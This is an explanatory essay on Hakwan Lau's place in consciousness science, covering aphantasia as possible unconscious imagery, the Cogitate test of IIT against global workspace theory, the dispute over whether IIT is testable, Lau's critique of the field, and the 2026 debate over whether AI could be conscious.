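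Dawes and colleagues interpreted aphantasia as a real absence of voluntary images. Their questionnaires could not establish this, because someone who formed images without experiencing them would give the same answers. The researchers relied on earlier experiments with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience alternates between them. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand usually makes people more likely to see it first. Several studies found no such effect in people with aphantasia.

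Lau took the opposite view in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, a letter he published with Michel, Morales and colleagues in late 2024. They proposed that most people with aphantasia form images but do not experience them. Some people with aphantasia do as well as others at mental rotation, which involves judging whether two shapes match when one is turned. They also take longer the greater the angle, as people with imagery do. In another study, researchers could read the orientation of a remembered pattern from the visual cortex equally well in people with weak and strong imagery.

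The four co-authors, who included the philosopher Ned Block, answered the rivalry experiments by suggesting that an instruction to form an image may seem impossible to someone who has never experienced one, and they may not try. They also doubted that memory is worse in aphantasia. People who don't experience images may volunteer fewer details in an interview, but tests that make them choose between answers show that they have stored the information. Some of the findings they questioned came from a 2022 study led by Dawes, so Lau was publicly disagreeing with a member of his own laboratory.

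If the proposal is right, people can use information in reasoning without experiencing it, which Michel and colleagues call "blank access". They did not claim that aphantasia is normal imagery without the experience. People with aphantasia are slower at mental rotation, and the condition probably has more than one form. Michel and colleagues do not mention perceptual reality monitoring in the letter, but it is compatible with their proposal because the sensory activity would be present and the monitor would fail to tag it as imagination.

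The argument is weakest where it infers imagery from task performance. Phillips's *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* suggests that many people with aphantasia have lost imagery of how objects look but kept imagery of where things are. This conscious spatial imagery could be enough for mental rotation. Speed and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some evidence against the idea that people with aphantasia simply don't try to form images. It cued images indirectly, through colours that participants had learned to associate with patterns, and still found no effect on rivalry in people with aphantasia.

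Chang, Zhang and colleagues later scanned the brains of 15 people with aphantasia and 16 with typical imagery. Dolan (2025) reported in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* that activity in the early visual cortex of those with aphantasia reflected what they were trying to imagine, but differed from the activity in people who experience images. Joel Pearson, who had also worked on the 2020 questionnaire study, was one of the researchers.

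This is somewhat encouraging for Lau's side, since something visual does seem to happen. But a philosophical commentary, *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, points out that the activity may differ from ordinary imagery in content or format, in which case it is unclear why it would count as an image. A conference abstract, *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, is more favourable to Lau. It reports features shared with ordinary perception, and researchers could identify imagined objects almost as well in people with aphantasia as in others.

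Bartolomeo and Arcangeli dispute the comparison between aphantasia and blindsight. According to a summary of Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, people with blindsight usually do only slightly better than chance, while people with aphantasia often do as well as anyone else. Some blindsight patients do far better than that, which weakens the contrast. Bartolomeo and Arcangeli's stronger point is that blindsight patients feel they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia often say they "just know" that, for example, spinach is darker than lettuce. Knowing without seeing is not much like blindsight, though it is compatible with blank access.

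Michel and colleagues had suggested testing whether aphantasia resembles blindsight by measuring how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy in imagery tasks. If it does, confidence should be a poor guide to accuracy in people with aphantasia. The evidence they cited was preliminary, and Speed and colleagues describe it as a study of a single person with aphantasia.

Such a test suited the interests of Lau's laboratory, but the laboratory appears to have published no experiment on imagery or aphantasia. It also has no known brain-stimulation or 7-tesla studies, though Lau had planned both. Its known contribution on aphantasia is the letter, which came out after the laboratory had closed and lists RIKEN as one of Lau's three affiliations. Three years is a short time to set up a laboratory and finish such experiments, and some of the work may still appear under other institutions' names.

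A team at the Paris Brain Institute published a 7-tesla study of aphantasia in 2025. According to Neuroscience News' *Aphantasia*, people with the condition used similar brain areas to everyone else when they tried to imagine things, but those areas worked together less closely. The study compared brain regions, so it did not answer Lau's planned question about the layers of the cortex.

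## Lau's criticism of consciousness science and his move to Korea

In 2023, two years after Lau moved to RIKEN, a long-planned experiment turned his disagreements with other consciousness researchers into a public dispute. He had taken part in the early planning at a March 2018 workshop in Seattle, where 14 people discussed experiments that could decide between theories of consciousness. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, held the workshop, and Lau attended as an advocate of higher-order theories, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

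The group could not find predictions that separated higher-order theories from global neuronal workspace theory, Stanislas Dehaene's version of the global view. It left higher-order theories to another project, involving Lau and the philosopher Ned Block. The first experiment compared the workspace theory with neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT).

### The Cogitate experiment

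In the workspace theory, the broadcast that makes an image conscious relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, so there should be a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appears and another when it disappears. IIT's supporters expect experience to depend on a "hot zone" at the back of the brain, which should stay active and synchronised for as long as the experience lasts.

A group of laboratories called the Cogitate consortium tested these predictions on 256 people, using functional MRI, recordings of the brain's magnetic field, and electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each and responded to certain targets. The theorists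 agreed in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure. They were supposed to stay out of data collection and analysis, but the consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists the IIT proponent Melanie Boly as the head of one recording site.

| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the image? | As predicted, at the back of the brain | The prefrontal cortex distinguished faces from objects, but mostly not which way a face was turned |
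| How long does the activity last? | Some areas stayed active as long as the image did, but information about orientation faded | A burst when the image appeared, but none when it disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back did so only briefly | No support on the agreed measure, some on another |

The consortium declared no winner, but its public presentation in New York on 23 June 2023 looked like a contest. It featured rock music, a rap about consciousness and a giant red and green chart on which IIT had more green. Boly told the audience that the results supported IIT's claim that areas at the back of the brain are enough for consciousness. Block pointed out that other theories also locate consciousness there. Megan Peters, Lau's former postdoc, objected to news coverage that treated the experiment as a contest between only two theories.

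Lau posted an open review titled "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?", which The Transmitter's *Hakwan Lau* lists among his selected articles. His question has some force because, in the published results, only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible, and about half of those were mostly in early visual areas. Boly suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony, which is possible because only 12 electrodes were in the first two visual areas.

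The design also had a more basic limitation, which was that participants saw every image clearly, so the experiment never compared seeing with not seeing. Activity specific to faces might underlie the experience of a face, or it might only help the brain to recognise one. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to find the brain basis of consciousness. If a theory says that an experience requires some mechanism, and people plainly have the experience without it, that counts against the theory.

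That is a good defence of the failed predictions, but it does not help Boly, who relied on the successful ones. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories.

Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, was not tested, and the results did little to undermine it. The weak prefrontal signals for orientation are a problem for higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of an experience, but the monitor in Lau's theory does not need a copy of the image.

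### Is integrated information theory testable?

In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers, including Lau, signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading, empirically tested theory.

Tononi had started from experience itself, listing five properties that he believes every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, it has structure, it is rich in information, it is unified, and it excludes other experiences. He then looked for a mathematical description of physical systems with matching properties. The result is phi, a quantity that measures how far a system's influence on itself exceeds what its parts could do separately. A camera sensor records a lot of information, but each of its points works independently, so dividing the sensor in two changes nothing and its phi is zero. A network whose parts all affect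 one another can have a high phi, which would make it conscious according to IIT.

In April 2025, many of the letter's signatories developed their case in a *Nature Neuroscience* comment, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Yan, Wokke and colleagues, 2025), which called IIT's core claims "untestable even in principle". Lau was a co-author, as were Ian Phillips, who disputes Lau's view of blindsight, and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who is more hopeful than Lau about the field. People outside Lau's camp therefore share the objection to IIT, though the number who share it does not make the argument stronger.

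A well-known argument that IIT is untestable is the "unfolding argument", which Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog, who both co-wrote the comment, had helped to develop some years earlier. For a network with many feedback loops and a high phi, an engineer could in principle build a larger network in which signals only travel forwards, and which gives the same output for every input. IIT implies that this second network has no experience, but both networks would give identical answers to any question about what they see. Researchers learn about experience from what people say and do, and no experiment that relies on this evidence could show that IIT was right about the difference.

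IIT's defenders can reply that they have made predictions about the human brain and tested them. Tononi, Boly and their colleague Christof Koch co-wrote the Cogitate paper, which acknowledges that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly but treats their claims about the brain as testable. One of IIT's predictions then failed, which could not have happened if the theory predicted nothing. Its rival had the same difficulty and arguably did worse. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a November 2023 commentary, remarked that if IIT had not won, its contender "certainly did worse".

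This is a strong reply to the charge that IIT can't be tested against evidence, but a weaker one to the 2025 comment's charge, which is about the theory's core. Ferrante and colleagues concede that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the claim about the brain and keeping the mathematics. If so, a successful prediction about the hot zone would not confirm phi either. The workspace theory has this problem too, but its core is about how information functions in the brain, so the unfolding argument does not apply to it in the same way.

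The Cogitate paper appeared in *Nature* on 30 April 2025. In June, five of the researchers who had written the comment sent a letter to the journal (Snyder, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In its title, which begins *Adversarial collaborations*, they insist that all theories must face critical evaluation.

### "The End of Consciousness"

By then, Lau's criticism had gone well beyond IIT. On 23 May 2024, about three months before he left RIKEN, he gave a lecture called "The End of Consciousness" at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He later used the same title for a preprint and described it as a personal reflection.

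His first claim is that researchers who say they study subjective experience often study the ability to perceive things and respond to them instead. In the lecture abstract published by the UCSB SAGE Center, Lau wrote that philosophers had helped clear up this conceptual confusion early on, but that the field had since slipped back into it. He gave claims about conscious AI and animals as examples.

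Lau's second claim in the preprint was that exaggerated media coverage influences funding, editorial decisions, peer review and jobs in consciousness science, whereas researchers in most sciences can ignore it as noise. He blamed the funding system, which he called biased towards populism, rather than individuals. He also thought that the confusion benefits certain theories, whose supporters then become allies. As a result, some of the best work on consciousness might stop using the word.

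The conceptual claim has better evidence. Blindsight supports it, unless Phillips's interpretation of blindsight is correct. The Cogitate experiment was large and careful, but it could not separate experience from the processing of clearly visible images.

Itay Yaron and colleagues surveyed more than 400 experiments and found that they could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) reports that only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested more than one. These figures show a bias towards confirmation, which fits Lau's complaint that evidence does too little to constrain the theories, though they do not show that the researchers had confused two meanings of "consciousness".

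There is less evidence for the second claim. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, started the series of contests between theories and promotes the results, so funding and publicity are clearly linked. Its *COGITATE* (2025) credits such projects with "establishing new methodological standards". But the foundation committed its money years before the New York event, so coverage of that event cannot explain the grant. *Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and published it almost two years later, after several rounds of revision, and the reviews are public. This suggests that the editors were not rushing to exploit a popular story.

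Public agencies also fund this research. The US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation supported a three-day workshop on consciousness in June 2023, and Lau had held a large federal grant for work on metacognition. Supporting his claim would require comparing similar projects that did and did not attract media attention. Lau has seen hiring and grant-making from the inside, so his testimony has some value, but supporters of his own theory compete for the same money and jobs.

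Biyu He, who organised the 2023 workshop, was more optimistic about the field and wanted closer ties with research on memory, emotion and attention. *Integrating Consciousness Science with Cognitive Neuroscience* (He, 2024) described a "coming-of-age moment" after five years of exponential growth. Closer ties need not conflict with Lau's complaint that researchers mix experience with general cognition, because He's examples depend on keeping the two apart. People with damage to the hippocampus, for instance, can have poor conscious memory for events and still learn to recognise an image after one exposure. Lau also accepts that the field has grown, but has doubts about what it is measuring.

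Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth describe a sense of "uneasy stasis" in the field and cite a review that counted over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They expect progress from testable theories, large studies across many laboratories and more contests between rival theories, such as Cogitate, which Mudrik helped lead. They also want more attention to what experiences are like, which Lau would probably welcome. They differ from him mainly in believing that the field can correct itself. Lau wrote that he was not optimistic about resolving its systemic problems.

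### The move to Korea

In September 2024, Lau became co-director of the Center for Neuroscience Imaging Research at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, alongside its director, Sung-ki Kim. He also became a professor of biomedical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University.

Lau told SKKU News that the decision to move had been easy because Kim's team had expertise in MRI physics. That reason fits the plans for high-resolution scanning that he had taken to RIKEN.

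Lau is not known to have linked the move to his disillusionment. The lecture in Santa Barbara came only a few months earlier, but the timing is not evidence of a motive, and he kept working on consciousness afterwards.

In Korea, he set out to discover why humans experience the world differently from other animals, and what the unusually developed human prefrontal cortex contributes. He planned to combine safe methods for studying people with more invasive techniques in rodents. The Institute for Basic Science lists five keywords for his research: fMRI, perception, prefrontal cortex, neurofeedback and computational neuroscience. The list does not include "consciousness". He had predicted in his lecture that the word would be missing from some of the best work, though a short institutional profile is weak evidence.

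### The 2026 *Neuron* paper

On 26 May 2026, Lau returned to the conceptual argument with a paper in the journal *Neuron*, *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, his co-authors were Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, who had led the work on fear and neurofeedback; Jun Seo Hwang; and Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his research on fear.

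The paper concerns the standard way of studying consciousness, which is to compare brain activity when people see something with activity when they do not. The problem, which Lau and Passingham had tried to solve in 2006, is that people usually also process things better when they see them. When a mask hides a word, for example, people also lose much of their ability to read it, remember it and act on it.

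Binocular rivalry comparisons still mix conscious experience with fuller processing. They seem fairer because the pictures stay the same while the experience alternates, but the picture someone currently sees also gets fuller processing than the one they don't see.

Lau and his colleagues think patients with blindsight or hemispatial neglect offer a better comparison. People with neglect are unaware of things on one side of space after brain damage, but information from that side can still influence what they do. The Asia Business Daily reported that the researchers see both conditions as evidence that processing information is not the same as experiencing it.

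This affects claims about AI, animals, fetuses and organoids (small pieces of lab-grown, brain-like tissue). Suppose masking studies find that long-lasting brain activity accompanies seeing, and a researcher then finds similar activity in an insect and concludes that the insect is conscious. If long-lasting activity is a sign of thorough processing, the finding shows only that the insect processes information thoroughly. For the same reason, the absence of such activity in an organoid would not show that it has no experience.

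Lau said that the paper's aim was to examine the scientific basis for judging whether any of these things is conscious. It draws no conclusion about whether they are. He and his colleagues compared the present situation with the late nineteenth century, when psychologists readily inferred animal consciousness from behaviour that looked human. Behaviourism followed, and for decades most of psychology avoided the subject. They also discussed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which raised the possibility of experience in insects and molluscs. Lau had already criticised such statements in "Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress", an article for The Transmitter.

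The proposed remedy also has difficulties. Damage to the visual cortex reduces processing as well as experience, so patients with blindsight are useful because they retain some abilities, even though they lose more than experience. Such patients are also rare, and if Phillips is right about blindsight, the comparison loses much of its value. There may be alternatives that do not require brain damage. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* recommends asking people to rate their awareness on a validated scale with several steps instead of answering only "seen" or "unseen", which could help separate brain activity linked to experience from activity that drives behaviour.

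### The dispute over conscious AI

Later in 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Block and Tononi took a firmer position in *Nature*. They concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. They argued that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that running the right computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that some theories tie consciousness to a particular physical basis.

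IIT is such a theory, since phi depends on a machine's physical structure, not the program it runs. Seth had earlier linked consciousness to being alive in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He allowed that artificial consciousness would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

Lau agrees that intelligence does not establish consciousness, but as a functionalist he has no reason to rule out consciousness in a machine just because it is made of silicon. The *Neuron* paper also makes the default position harder to defend on scientific grounds. If the experiments behind current theories mix experience with processing, the theories are an uncertain guide to which machines lack consciousness as well as to which have it. The default might still be sensible for practical reasons, such as Seth, Block and Tononi's worry that concern for AI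 could distract from the welfare of people and animals.

Stephen Fleming, who had worked with Lau on measuring metacognition, replied to the *Nature* article on 1 December 2026. His reply, *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), focused on the distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He argued that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it includes performing any function. Under that definition, anything an AI system did would count as more intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness, so the question would be settled before anyone ran an experiment.

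Fleming pointed out that research on humans has linked consciousness to particular functions, including metacognition, agency and making information widely available in the brain, and that scientists can test for these in machines. Whether these functions depend on biological details is an open question, and if they do, engineers might one day reproduce those details in silicon. He accepted that fluent language tempts people to see a mind in a chatbot when they would not see one in AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. He also suggested that moral status might depend on biological features such as frailty, so a machine could have the functions people associate with consciousness without deserving moral concern.

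In the post, Fleming compared the idea of a consciousness separate from all behaviour and function to *élan vital*, the special spark that some nineteenth-century thinkers believed living things must contain. Biologists stopped needing the idea of *élan vital* once they could explain what living things do.

Lau's work gives some support to both sides. If he is right about blindsight, good performance by a machine proves little about whether it is conscious. But researchers know that blindsight patients lack the experience of seeing only because the patients say so, and saying so is itself something a person does. Under Seth, Block and Tononi's definition, that report would be another part of intelligence, while for Fleming it is the kind of difference that a science of consciousness can measure. Fleming's argument has a weak point too, because many of the human studies he relies on use the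 comparisons that Lau and his colleagues criticised in *Neuron*.
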